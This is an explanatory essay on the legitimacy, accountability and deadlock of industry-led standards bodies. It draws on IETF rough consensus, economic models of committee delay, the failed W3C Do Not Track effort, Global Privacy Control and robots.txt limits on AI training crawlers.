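# Industry-led AI standards bodies and safety forums: legitimacy, accountability and deadlock

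## What industry-led bodies are and what legitimacy means for them

An industry-led body is a private organisation in which companies agree on how a technology should work or how its makers should behave. Companies run these bodies, fund them or supply the people who draft their documents. In artificial intelligence (AI), they write much of what counts as a technical standard or a safe practice, including specifications for connecting AI systems to other software, tests of what a model can do, and advice on when a model needs extra safeguards. Governments both rely on this work and distrust it because so many of the people with the relevant expertise work at the companies.

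Yates and Murphy, who study the history of standards, trace industry-led standard-setting to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century, where technical committees worked towards consensus on a specification and firms then adopted it voluntarily. National and international organisations took up the method in the early twentieth century. Most industrial standards still come about this way, rather than through regulators or the market, and they largely serve the public. This raises the old problem of what entitles a private committee to decide a matter for people who are not on it.

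### Four kinds of body

A *standards body* is an organisation that writes and publishes agreed technical specifications or practices. The oldest type is the *formal standards organisation*, which belongs to the system of national standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the US member. ISO is funded by members' subscriptions and sales of its standards. Its standards are voluntary unless someone else makes them compulsory.

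A *consortium* works outside that system, and its member companies typically found and fund it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), for example, writes specifications for web pages and browsers. Companies and other organisations pay dues to join, and most of its working groups are open to any member, according to *Part III: Governance, Process, and Getting Things Done*, a chapter of a practice guide for standards lawyers. W3C specifications are voluntary too. Such bodies are numerous. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) cites one list of 298 standards bodies in information and communications technology and another of more than 400, both as of 2009.

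A *safety forum* lets AI developers share safety practices and information, but it cannot make binding rules. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, admits only firms that can show a track record on safety and the expertise and resources to develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose models at scale. Member fees fund the forum and members' representatives make up its operating board, according to its *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $3 million for the latest year. The forum mostly publishes issue briefs and technical reports.

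A *self-regulatory organisation* (SRO), by contrast, both writes and enforces rules for its industry, normally under a government supervisor. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees American securities brokers with authority from Congress. It has more than 3,250 member firms, which pay it fees, and a broker that dislikes the rules cannot simply resign and keep dealing with the public.

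Some organisations fit none of these descriptions well. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes core internet standards, has no formal membership. Its participants represent themselves rather than their employers, as internet governance scholar Milton Mueller stressed in a keynote speech (Internet Governance Project, 2024).

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

An industry-led body might publish a standard for the log that a customer-service chatbot must keep of its conversations and errors. Nobody has to follow the standard when it is published, but a year later many firms may have no real choice.

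Law is the most direct route. A legislature can cite a standard in a statute, or a regulator can accept compliance with it as evidence of compliance with the law, as the European Union does with its harmonised standards. Trade law also pushes governments towards international standards. *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) explains that the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to use these standards as a basis for regulation, but leaves them some freedom over which standard to use and how. A committee's text can therefore become part of the law in a country that had no representative on the committee.

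Even without a statute, buyers and insurers can press firms to follow a standard. A ministry can require the log specification in its tenders, a bank can write it into the contract with its chatbot supplier, and an insurer can refuse cover to firms without the log or charge them more. A whole system of governance can even be based on private contracts. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, exercises its authority through them.

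A standard can spread through the market without anyone requiring it. When products have to work together, each additional user of a format makes it more valuable to the others, which economists call a network effect. Simcoe describes compatibility standards as self-enforcing for this reason, but also as hard to establish, because firms and users often wait to see whether a new technology will succeed.

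This last route suits some AI standards better than others. A shared format for connecting a model to a database becomes more useful with every firm that adopts it. A rule that developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities lacks this advantage, because a developer that runs the tests gains no compatibility when rivals run them too, and it bears a cost that rivals avoid if they skip them. Safety practices will therefore usually need backing from a law, a large buyer or an insurer.

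### Input, process and output legitimacy

A body has *legitimacy* when the people who must live with its decisions believe it has the right to make them. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, defines legitimacy by its effect, which is that people feel obliged to comply with a policy even when it goes against their interests and they could easily evade it. The need for legitimacy therefore grows with the interests at stake. Few people care who set the pitch of a screw thread, but a rule on when a company may release a model that could help someone make a weapon needs a much better justification.

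Scharpf distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from including or representing the people a decision affects, which he sums up as government by the people. *Output legitimacy* comes from results that work and serve those people, which he sums up as government for the people. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), Schmidt argued that this pair leaves out the "black box" of decision-making between input and output. She called the missing part throughput legitimacy; a plainer name is *process legitimacy*. It depends on whether the procedure is efficient, transparent, open to consultation and accountable.

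Suppose that six firms which sell most of the world's chatbots form the committee on the log specification. They invite no customers, consumer groups or small competitors, meet in private, and publish no minutes. Within five months they have a working format that helps people find faults sooner and lets auditors read every vendor's logs with the same software. The committee has strong output legitimacy but very little input or process legitimacy. This may trouble nobody until a privacy group discovers that the format keeps customers' conversations for two years. The firms can point to the faults they have caught, but they have no good explanation of why six vendors should be the ones to weigh fault-finding against other people's privacy.

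Opening the committee might have produced a better retention rule, or it might have meant no rule for three years. Schmidt argues that a change in any one kind of legitimacy affects the other two, for better or worse, and she disputes the common assumption that one can improve only at the others' expense. In a later chapter, *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), she says good process is essential but can't replace input or output.

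Scharpf and Schmidt apply these concepts to the European Union, which has citizens and elections. A standards body has neither, so its claims to input legitimacy are weak. Scharpf himself warns that not every group of people forms a *demos*, a political community in which a majority may legitimately bind the rest. In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, Lu Heng makes a related argument against *multistakeholder* processes, in which companies, governments, civil society and technical experts all take part. He argues that people do not authorise a decision merely by being affected by it. He notes that a recent ICANN meeting drew 2,195 attendees and an average of 47 people in the room per session, which may make for a useful discussion but is not a mandate. Lu runs LARUS, a company with a commercial interest in looser control of internet addresses, and he proposes letting network operators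 decide what they operate, though operators are not the public either. His distinction is still valid, and it applies to any AI body that offers a long list of participants as proof of its right to decide.

### Accountability and capture

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. "Forum" here means whoever calls the actor to account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, not a safety forum. This definition is narrower than the word's frequent use as general praise, and one can check whether it is met.

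For Bovens, an actor is accountable only if it can face consequences; otherwise it is merely providing information. Those consequences can include a fine, a veto or bad publicity that ends a career. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act.

Transparency and consultation are often used in place of accountability, but neither meets this test. Transparency gives a forum information, but publishing a report does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consultation happens before a decision, while accountability concerns what the actor has already done. If the six chatbot vendors published their minutes and held a public hearing, their process would be much better, but they would still not have to answer to anyone outside the group.

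A body can also be accountable to the wrong people. *Capture* is control of a rule-making body by the interests that its rules are meant to bind. A government agency's board full of regulated companies would be alarming evidence of capture, but an industry-led body includes those companies by design, so their presence proves little. Better evidence is whether the body's rules ever burden its dominant members, and whether anyone else could have stopped a rule that served only those members.

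### An official yardstick: the WTO principles

The WTO agreement gives legal weight to "international standards", so it became necessary to define which standards qualify. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for the agreement adopted six principles for developing such standards. It reconfirmed its position in 2009, according to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*.

- *Transparency*: outsiders can learn what work is under way and have time to comment on drafts.
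- *Openness*: participation is open on non-discriminatory terms.
- *Impartiality and consensus*: the process favours no particular supplier, country or region, and the body tries to reconcile conflicting views.
- *Effectiveness and relevance*: the standard meets a real regulatory or market need.
- *Coherence*: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of others.
- *Development dimension*: developing countries get practical help to take part.

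Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, concludes that the process makes a standard international, not the name of the body, so a consortium could qualify and an old, respected institution could fail. As a yardstick, the list is strongest on process. Openness and the development dimension relate to input, and effectiveness relates to output. The six headings do not include accountability in Bovens's sense, and a body could follow all of them without giving any outsider the power to overturn a decision.

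### Paralysis and non-adoption

*Paralysis* is a body's failure to decide, to decide in time, or to agree on anything that requires its members to give something up. The last form is easy to miss because the body may still publish a great deal. *Non-adoption* occurs when those who would have to apply a finished standard ignore it. In that case the committee has done its job, and the problem is the incentives of people outside it, or of members who signed and then did nothing.

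Consensus rules contribute much to paralysis. ANSI's definition of consensus, which Simcoe quotes, requires more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and an effort to resolve every objection. The IETF has its own version, called rough consensus. Such a rule protects minorities, but it also lets every member with a stake block or at least delay a decision.

Simcoe's bargaining model shows when members will use that power. Each member sponsors a design, and designs can improve from one round to the next. In every round, the member with the best design makes an offer, which may include concessions, and the offer passes only if all members accept it. The result depends on how much a member privately gains from having its own design chosen, and on what share of the value given up in a concession reaches the other side.

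In a hypothetical example, two companies each have a design for the chatbot log. Any standard is worth 10 to each company, and the winner gains another 6 because it doesn't have to rebuild its product. Another round of meetings takes 1 off each company's gain and gives the current loser an even chance of winning. The loser would get 10 by accepting now but can expect 12 by holding out (the average of 16 and 10, minus 1), so it holds out.

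The leader could offer a concession worth 2 and keep 14, which beats the 12 it expects from another round. But standards bodies seldom allow cash payments, and technical compromises or patent licences may take more from the giver than they give the receiver. If only a quarter of the value arrives, the leader must give up 8 to deliver 2, which leaves it with 8, so it too prefers to wait. Without the private gain of 6, holding out brings an expected 9 against 10 for accepting, and the two settle at once. Simcoe's general result is that the search for consensus takes too long if and only if members have private gains to fight over and concessions take more from the giver than they give the receiver.

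Delay can be useful in this model because waiting can yield a better design. Simcoe also cites earlier work by Farrell and Saloner in which committees are slower than markets but more likely to reach a common standard. The model treats consensus as unanimity, so it overstates the power of a lone objector in a body that is allowed to overrule them.

For safety rules, the model is, if anything, too optimistic, because it assumes that everyone gains from having some standard. A developer that would have to postpone a product under a testing rule may prefer no rule at all, and so benefit from delay. Other members can dilute the text until it no longer constrains the developer, which leaves the body just as paralysed, or they can outvote the developer. Outvoting it achieves little if the standard is voluntary, because the developer can decline to apply it. Dissatisfied firms can also take their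 proposal to a body more likely to accept it. Scharpf describes the same tension in constitutions, where safeguards against abuse add veto positions and so reduce the capacity to act.

### Five questions for the cases

In the 2024 keynote Mueller complained that any organisation can call itself multistakeholder by inviting enough people. What matters, he said, is "who decides? And how do they decide?" His two questions make up the second item below, and the other four items concern membership, outside control, money and deadlock. All five suit an internet registry as well as a club of AI developers:

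1. Who may join, and on what terms?
2. Who decides, and by what rule?
3. Who can overrule the decision or punish the body for it?
4. Who pays, and could the body survive if its largest funder left?
5. What happens when there is no agreement: does the work stop, does someone else decide, or do the companies carry on as before?

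## The IETF: rough consensus and the cost of commercial stakes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the specifications that let computers on different networks exchange data, including the TCP/IP protocols at the internet's core. Academic and government researchers dominated it when it began in 1986, and its meetings in 1990 drew only about 100 people. By 2000, its decisions mattered greatly to some of the world's largest technology companies. No government gave it this role and nobody has to follow its standards, so its legitimacy rests largely on its procedure. Economists can use the detailed public record of that procedure to estimate how much commercial interests slow a committee down.

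### From draft to standard

The IETF has no formal membership, so anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project, says an idea had to succeed or fail on its merits.

Work begins when participants identify a problem and ask to form a working group. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of experienced participants, must approve the group, which stops rival camps from each setting up their own. Anyone can then post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. The group debates drafts by email and at three IETF meetings a year, while the authors revise them. A draft expires after six months without a revision. Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that had been revised at least once, and 933 of them expired.

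When the discussion settles, the chair of the working group decides whether there is rough consensus. If there is, the chair issues a "last call" for comments within the group and sends the draft to the IESG. The IESG issues a second last call to the whole IETF, reviews the text, and either approves it or sends it back. Any IESG member can hold up a draft by entering a formal objection, which the authors have to resolve. An approved draft becomes a Request for Comments (RFC). Some RFCs are standards, while others are informational or experimental and carry no endorsement.

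A participant who thinks the chair made the wrong decision can appeal to the area director who supervises the group, then to the IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which looks after the internet's overall design. The trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent non-profit, hear only complaints that the rules themselves are inadequate. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, since each level can demand reasons and overturn the decision. But the people who hear most appeals are IETF participants, and no regulator oversees them.

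### What makes consensus rough

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014; RFC 7282) sets out the test a chair should apply. A group has full consensus when nobody has a specific objection left, even if the solution is not everyone's favourite. Consensus is rough when someone still objects, but the group has properly considered the objection and has good reason to go ahead anyway. The group must address every objection but need not accommodate them all.

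The test affects how a chair should put the question. If the chair asks "Is everyone OK with format A?", everyone who prefers format B complains; if the chair then asks about B, the rest complain and the group appears deadlocked. Resnick recommends asking whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. Many objections then turn out to be matters of taste, and the group can examine the real faults.

In one of his examples, a working group has more than 100 active participants, and nearly all of them want to publish a protocol. A few object that it will congest the network and cannot back off when it does. At last call, 100 people write to say that the document is ready, but there is still no rough consensus because nobody has answered the objection. If the group had examined the problem and found that it wasn't worth fixing, the chair could have overruled the objectors.

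In the reverse case, half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group. One of them wants a more elegant algorithm that runs especially well on their own hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm works well enough, even on that hardware, and carries less risk. The objector then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may then declare rough consensus despite the 100 objections, because the group has already answered the only argument behind them. Resnick admits that this is probably the hardest decision a chair could face, and that an appeal against it would be extremely difficult to settle.

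Deciding by the weight of reasons makes it pointless for a large company to fill the room with supporters. It also excludes two kinds of false agreement that leave technical faults in place. In one, objectors give up because they are tired of arguing. In the other, two rivals stop attacking each other's proposals so that both get into the standard.

Chairs sometimes ask each side of a question to hum, to gauge support without an exact count. Resnick wants chairs to use the hum to decide where discussion should start. He complains that some declare the louder side the winner, and he warns that the order of the questions can change the result.

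The system's weak point is that it depends on the chair to judge whether an objection has been answered well enough. Participants also disagreed about whether Resnick was describing the IETF as it was. Older rules said that the "dominant view" should prevail, and that 51% agreement was too little for rough consensus while 99% was more than it required. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that his text changed existing practice under the guise of clarifying it. Resnick acknowledged the change, and his document is not binding. In *Introducing the Meetecho Virtual Hum tool*, a later message to IETF attendees, he wrote that many chairs and participants nevertheless consider it a good guide.

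### The revolt of 1992

The IETF's attachment to rough consensus owes much to a quarrel over who should decide. By the early 1990s its engineers could see that the internet would run out of addresses. The existing Internet Protocol used 32-bit addresses, which allowed for about 4.3 billion, and early allocations had wasted many. One candidate to replace it was the Connectionless Network Protocol (CLNP), which had much longer addresses and belonged to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival family of protocols from the formal standards organisations. According to CircleID's *The IETF Evolution* (2021), the US Defense Department, most commercial network companies and Europe had committed to OSI.

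In June 1992 the IAB met in Kobe, Japan, and proposed to base the next version of the Internet Protocol on CLNP. The technical case was reasonable, since the specification already existed, some equipment supported it, and the shortage of addresses looked urgent. But IETF participants were still working on alternatives, and the IAB had not sought their agreement. The IAB was a small group of senior figures whom the participants had not chosen, and it had the final say over standards. Many engineers felt that it was handing the internet over to its competitors.

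The protest peaked a month later at the IETF meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the IAB withdrew its proposal. In a talk there, David Clark of MIT, who had helped design the internet's architecture, gave the IETF its unofficial motto: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Running code means working implementations, which IETF engineers trust more than designs on paper.

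The IAB had little choice but to retreat. It could approve a standard, but only the engineers could build it into their networks, and they no longer accepted the IAB's right to decide. They objected to how the IAB had made the decision as much as to CLNP itself.

A working group called POISED then moved the approval of standards to the IESG and left the IAB with architectural advice and appeals. A nominating committee now chooses the members of both. A lottery fills its ten voting seats from volunteers who have participated recently, and no more than two of the ten may have the same employer. The lottery suits a body that has no members and therefore no defined electorate. A company can still improve its odds of winning seats by urging its staff to volunteer, but the two-seat limit stops it from taking over the committee.

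A better process did not guarantee adoption. In 1994 the IETF chose IPv6 to succeed IPv4, rather than CLNP, which the IAB had preferred. More than thirty years later, much of the internet still runs on IPv4. Each network gained little by switching before the others did. CLNP might have met the same problem, so the slow spread of IPv6 does not prove that the IAB was right.

### What commercial stakes cost

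People with private-sector email addresses made up about half of the IETF's participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. They brought conflicts that had begun in the market. Microsoft and AOL, for example, submitted proposals to the same working group while fighting over instant messaging.

Simcoe tested whether this change slowed the IETF down, using drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Successful standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision. He measured commercial interest with his "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before a draft appeared.

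Simcoe found that standards took longer in the more commercial working groups, but informational and experimental RFCs did not. These RFCs cover similar technology and go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but they carry no endorsement for companies to fight over. If harder technology or slower reviewers explained the delay, both types of document should have taken longer.

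In his main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by 30 points over the period, which gives 30 × 7.8 = 234 days, or nearly eight months. Other versions of the analysis gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the total could be between four months and a year.

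This effect is large, but the IETF was evidently slowing for other reasons too. The time to reach consensus on a standard grew by about 49 days a year, or roughly 490 days over a decade, twice the increase that Simcoe's main estimate attributes to commercial participation. Informational and experimental documents also slowed, by 31 days a year, although companies had little reason to fight over them.

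The pattern of delays across protocols supports Simcoe's explanation. The effect was strongest for application and transport protocols, where companies were launching new products, and weaker for the lower-level protocols that the IETF had largely settled before the commercial rush. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer relative to the comparison documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade because they cannot offer a patent licence or a favour in another committee. The five-month difference is a less secure finding, because it shrank and was no longer statistically significant when he compared drafts within the same working group.

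The comparison may be flawed because authors who meet fierce resistance can give up on a standard and publish an informational document instead. One protocol for finding names on a local network went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before its authors made that switch. Simcoe corrected for such switches by using formal requirement words, such as "must" and "should", in a draft's first version to predict which type of document its authors had intended. This produced his highest estimate, 12.3 days per point, which suggests that the switches had hidden some of the delay. He did not establish whether the extra months of argument made the standards better or worse for users.

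The IETF has since become even slower. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from well under two years in 2001 to more than three years in 2020, and that protocols had become more complex. Its figures are not directly comparable with Simcoe's averages, and they do not show how much of the later delay came from commercial conflict.

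### A war of attrition

In Simcoe's bargaining model, rivals can offer each other concessions. When concessions are impossible, each side can only hold out until the other gives in, which economists call a war of attrition.

A simplified illustration shows how the stakes determine the delay. Two equally strong companies want different designs, and either design is better than none. Winning is worth an extra *d* to a company, and every month of waiting costs it *c*. A company will keep waiting as long as the chance that its rival gives up that month, multiplied by *d*, is greater than *c*. If the chance is smaller, the company should concede at once. Neither company can predict when the other will yield only if the two sides balance, which happens when each gives up at a monthly rate of *c/d*. With two companies the combined rate is *2c/d*, so the average wait is:

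*d / (2c)* months

If *d* is 12 and *c* is 1, the companies wait 6 months on average. If the stake doubles to 24, they wait 12. In the first case, each company spends 6 on average while waiting, so their combined spending equals the entire prize. Tossing a coin on the first day would have given each company the same even chance of winning without that expense.

A coin toss may pick the worse design. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, therefore built a fuller model in which each company privately knows the quality of its own proposal. A company with a good proposal has more to gain from winning and holds out longer, so the better proposal wins, but only after a delay that reveals which one it is.

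The length of the delay depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest. If the winner receives a share *W* of the standard's value and the loser a share *L*, vested interest is *v = (W − L)/L*. A split of 60 to 40 gives a *v* of 0.5, while 75 to 25 gives 2. A company with a proposal of a given quality will hold out for a time proportional to *v*, so it will hold out four times as long in the second case. With an equal split there is no delay, because both companies want the better design.

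When vested interest is high, two good proposals can block each other for a long time, and the eventual winner may be only slightly better than the loser. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral participant can often improve on this without knowing which proposal is better. The participant waits until the weaker proposals have probably dropped out, then picks one of the survivors at random. If vested interest is high enough, the participant should pick at once. In practice, companies might refuse to adopt a standard chosen at random over their own, and a committee known for random choices might attract poor proposals.

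An IETF chair has some power to end a contest, since rough consensus allows the chair to declare an objection answered. But the chair needs a technical reason, and may not have one if both designs work. Resnick mentions working groups that tossed a coin, though only to decide which proposal to discuss first.

In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe other ways to limit deadlock. A committee can start before companies have committed themselves to a design, but companies have little reason to contribute that early, so the work depends on universities and government laboratories. It can make disputed features optional, which reduces compatibility somewhat. It can also put the rival camps in separate groups, which works if the market has room for two standards but otherwise may only move the conflict elsewhere. Licensing rules that limit what a winner can charge for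 its patents address the cause of deadlock more directly, because they narrow the gap between *W* and *L*.

The model optimistically assumes that the company with the better proposal can wait longer than its rivals. But Farrell and Simcoe point out that small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' designs.

### Who takes part, and for whom

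Large firms can also afford to take part more often. Participants speak for themselves, but their employers usually pay for their time and travel, and people whose jobs depend on a product are likely to care what happens to it. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that participation cost a medium or large company $50,000 a year for each standards body. They expect such costs to leave committees with too many firms that have a vested interest in the outcome.

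The IETF has lowered some of these barriers. Its mailing lists are free, final decisions are supposed to be made on them, and people who can't afford the remote registration fee can ask for a waiver. Its funding comes from meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, whose main income comes from the .org domain registry, so it does not depend on one company's money. But it still takes years of unpaid or employer-funded work to follow a technical argument closely enough to influence it.

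The IETF is also geographically unrepresentative of the people who use the internet, though its openness has made it more international. McQuistin and colleagues found that North Americans fell from roughly three quarters of RFC authors in 2001 to under half in 2020. Most of the change came from Europe, and authors from Africa and South America remained rare.

Some people stay away from the IETF for reasons other than money. Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who did fieldwork there, argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that the organisation is formally open but has an exclusionary culture. She described an abrasive style of argument and a reliance on informal networks, which can drive away women, minorities and civil society groups. Defenders of the style reply that blunt criticism finds faults in a design before millions of people depend on it. The IETF has a code of conduct and a team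 that handles harassment complaints, which can restrain the worst behaviour but do little to help newcomers who lack contacts.

Missing participants are a particular problem for rough consensus. Resnick insists that a group must deal with a serious objection even if the person who raised it has disappeared. But if the people a protocol would harm never join the discussion, their objections may never come up.

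The IAB gave a partial answer in *The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890, 2020), written by Mark Nottingham. He argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. He asks participants to consult affected communities, look for harm to users, and design systems with software that acts on the user's behalf, as a web browser should. This is chiefly a claim to output legitimacy, with engineers acting as trustees for people who do not take part. Users cannot enforce this commitment, and the engineers still decide what is good for them. The engineers may also have to choose between groups of users, as in the IETF's current work on how websites can express preferences about AI's use of their content.

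The IETF has sometimes put users' security ahead of powerful companies' convenience. While it was preparing version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, banks and other operators of large networks asked for a way to keep decrypting traffic inside their own data centres. Opponents said this would weaken security for everyone. The working group did not reach consensus on the request, and the IETF published the standard in 2018 without the feature. Supporters took the idea to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which published its own variant the same year.

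## Do Not Track and AI crawling preferences: standards that need the receiver's consent

A web user can ask companies not to track them, and a publisher can ask AI developers not to train on its articles, but neither request works unless the recipient honours it, and the recipient often earns more by ignoring it. A standards body that tries to give such requests a shared meaning needs the recipients to agree on the text and then to apply it. Encryption, by contrast, protects a user even when the companies carrying the traffic dislike it, because the browser does the encrypting.

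Two groups have tried to standardise signals that work only if the receiver agrees to honour them. W3C's Do Not Track group worked from 2011 to 2019 and ended with a signal that most websites ignored. The IETF chartered its AI Preferences group (AIPREF) in January 2025. By November 2026, AIPREF had finished neither of its documents, but four large companies had promised to honour a signal it had not approved.

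### One bit, several meanings

Do Not Track lets a browser add a short line to every request it sends to a website. `DNT: 1` means the user does not want tracking, `DNT: 0` means the user accepts it, and no line means the user has not chosen. Three researchers proposed the idea in 2009, and Firefox offered it as a setting in 2011. The signal does not block tracking, so the website and its advertising partners decide how to respond.

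The pressure to respond came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its staff called for a Do Not Track mechanism in December 2010. The FTC could not impose one alone, but its chairman warned advertisers that Congress might legislate if they did nothing. W3C formed its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which represents the main American advertising associations, promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser signal within about nine months, provided the user had actively chosen to send it.

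Every server could read the Do Not Track signal, but the group could not agree on what a company had to do after receiving it. An advertising network might, for example, place ads on a news site and a shoe shop's site and recognise the same reader on both. Advertisers wanted the signal to stop the network from choosing ads based on the reader's browsing history across the two sites, but to let it keep collecting that history for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop, with narrow exceptions for tasks such as billing and fraud detection.

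Both camps helped with the drafting. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), the group's document on what a company must do to comply, lists past editors from Google and from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation. Small organisations still found it hard to take part. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, started W3C's *Do-Not-Track Community Group* so that consumer and privacy groups could contribute without joining all the calls and workshops.

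### Microsoft's default and the walkouts

In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user changed the setting. Advertisers might tolerate losing the few users who search for a privacy setting, but honouring a default in one of the most popular browsers would cost them far more. The default also gave them a good argument for refusing. The working group had agreed that the signal should express a user's deliberate choice, and advertisers could not tell from one bit whether a person or a software company had set it.

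Roy Fielding of Adobe, an editor of the technical specification, patched the widely used Apache server software to discard the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Apache's developers later removed the patch, but Yahoo said it would ignore the browser's signal. The DAA said it would not require its members to honour defaults set by browser makers. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

By then the group had lost several of its leading participants. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of its most active privacy advocates, resigned in July 2013 because he saw no viable path to consensus. Co-chair Peter Swire and the DAA left in September. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* quotes W3C's chief executive promising to carry on "with renewed momentum", but Swire was among those who expressed doubt.

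In a poll of the remaining participants that autumn, a majority of respondents (26) voted against proceeding on the terms that the group's leaders had proposed, according to a news report republished by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. Twenty said that working in the group was not in their interests, and 17 of those wanted to stop altogether. The new co-chair, Justin Brookman, called the results "hard to parse", and W3C kept the group going. According to *The End of Do Not Track*, Twitter and Pinterest had meanwhile agreed to honour the signal, but each decided for itself which kinds of tracking to stop.

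### A finished text that few applied

The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts, such as sites under separate control, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where it arose. In 2015 it published the technical specification as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C asks developers to try a specification, and the compliance document followed in 2016. Agreement had become easier partly because some of the strongest opponents had left, but they represented many of the companies that would have to apply the text.

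Under its last charter, from 2017 to 2019, the group tried to repurpose the signal for managing consent under EU privacy law. W3C closed the group in January 2019 and republished both documents as Notes, which carry no endorsement. According to W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, it did so because too few companies had deployed the signal to justify further work and there was no sign of planned support.

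Members disagreed over how to describe this failure. A draft statement in 2018 blamed it on too few W3C members being willing to implement the standard. Wendy Seltzer of W3C replied that too few websites were willing. The difference is important because most websites that would have had to obey the signal were never W3C members, so even unanimous agreement inside the group could not have committed them. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* blames browser companies for barely attempting the consent part of the specification, and publishers and advertisers for refusing to respect the signal. Baycloud sells consent software and had an interest in the standard's success.

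Do Not Track therefore failed in two stages. Until 2013 the main problem was that the group could not agree on what compliance meant. After 2015 there was a text, but companies did not adopt it. The first failure contributed to the second, because by the time the text appeared, the FTC's threat had faded and advertisers had little left to fear.

### California gives a signal legal force

California's first response was a 2013 law that required websites to disclose how they handled Do Not Track signals, but did not require them to honor the signals. A site could comply by stating that it did not respond to them, and many did.

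The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, gave residents the right to stop a business from selling their personal information. Regulations that took effect that August required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request to opt out. In October, a coalition of researchers, publishers and privacy companies launched Global Privacy Control (GPC), another one-bit signal, to make use of this rule. GPC is narrower than Do Not Track because it is a request that a site not sell the user's data or share it for advertising across other sites, and the site can still collect data for its own purposes. California law already defined these terms, so GPC's designers did not need advertisers to agree on them.

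In August 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. He alleged that Sephora let other companies collect its customers' data in return for advertising and analytics services, failed to tell customers that this counted as a sale, and ignored their GPC signals. Sephora paid $1.2 million and agreed to process the signals. Websites that ignored the signal were now accountable in Bovens's sense.

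Many Californians still couldn't easily send the signal, because Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in setting for it. Assembly Bill 566, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires browser makers to include one from January 2027. Users will have to turn it on themselves, which avoids another dispute like the one over Microsoft's default but will probably mean fewer people use it.

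A court can give legal force to an abandoned standard. In 2023 a regional court in Berlin held that a Do Not Track signal could be a valid objection under EU data protection law, and ruled against LinkedIn, which had told users that it did not respond to the signal.

### Why robots.txt cannot separate search from training

Publishers have had their own signal since 1994, when Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed robots.txt. In this text file, site owners state which parts of a website may be visited by crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. Hingle and Knodel (2025) stress in *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* that the file was a way for site owners to express their wishes and was never a security tool. The IETF made it a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022.

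The file contains groups of rules, each listing the paths that a named crawler may or may not fetch. A group marked with an asterisk covers every crawler that doesn't have its own group. If two rules conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies. A site owner can therefore allow Google's search crawler and disallow OpenAI's training crawler, as long as the owner knows both names and each crawler has only one purpose.

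A company can fetch a page once and use it for several purposes. A robots.txt rule controls only the fetching, so it cannot restrict the page to search once a search engine has a copy. In 2023 Google offered a partial remedy called Google-Extended, a name that sites can block as they would a crawler to keep their pages out of training for its Gemini models. But Google-Extended did not control AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. Until 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, a site could keep a page out of Google's AI features only by leaving Search or giving up the ordinary excerpts in search results.

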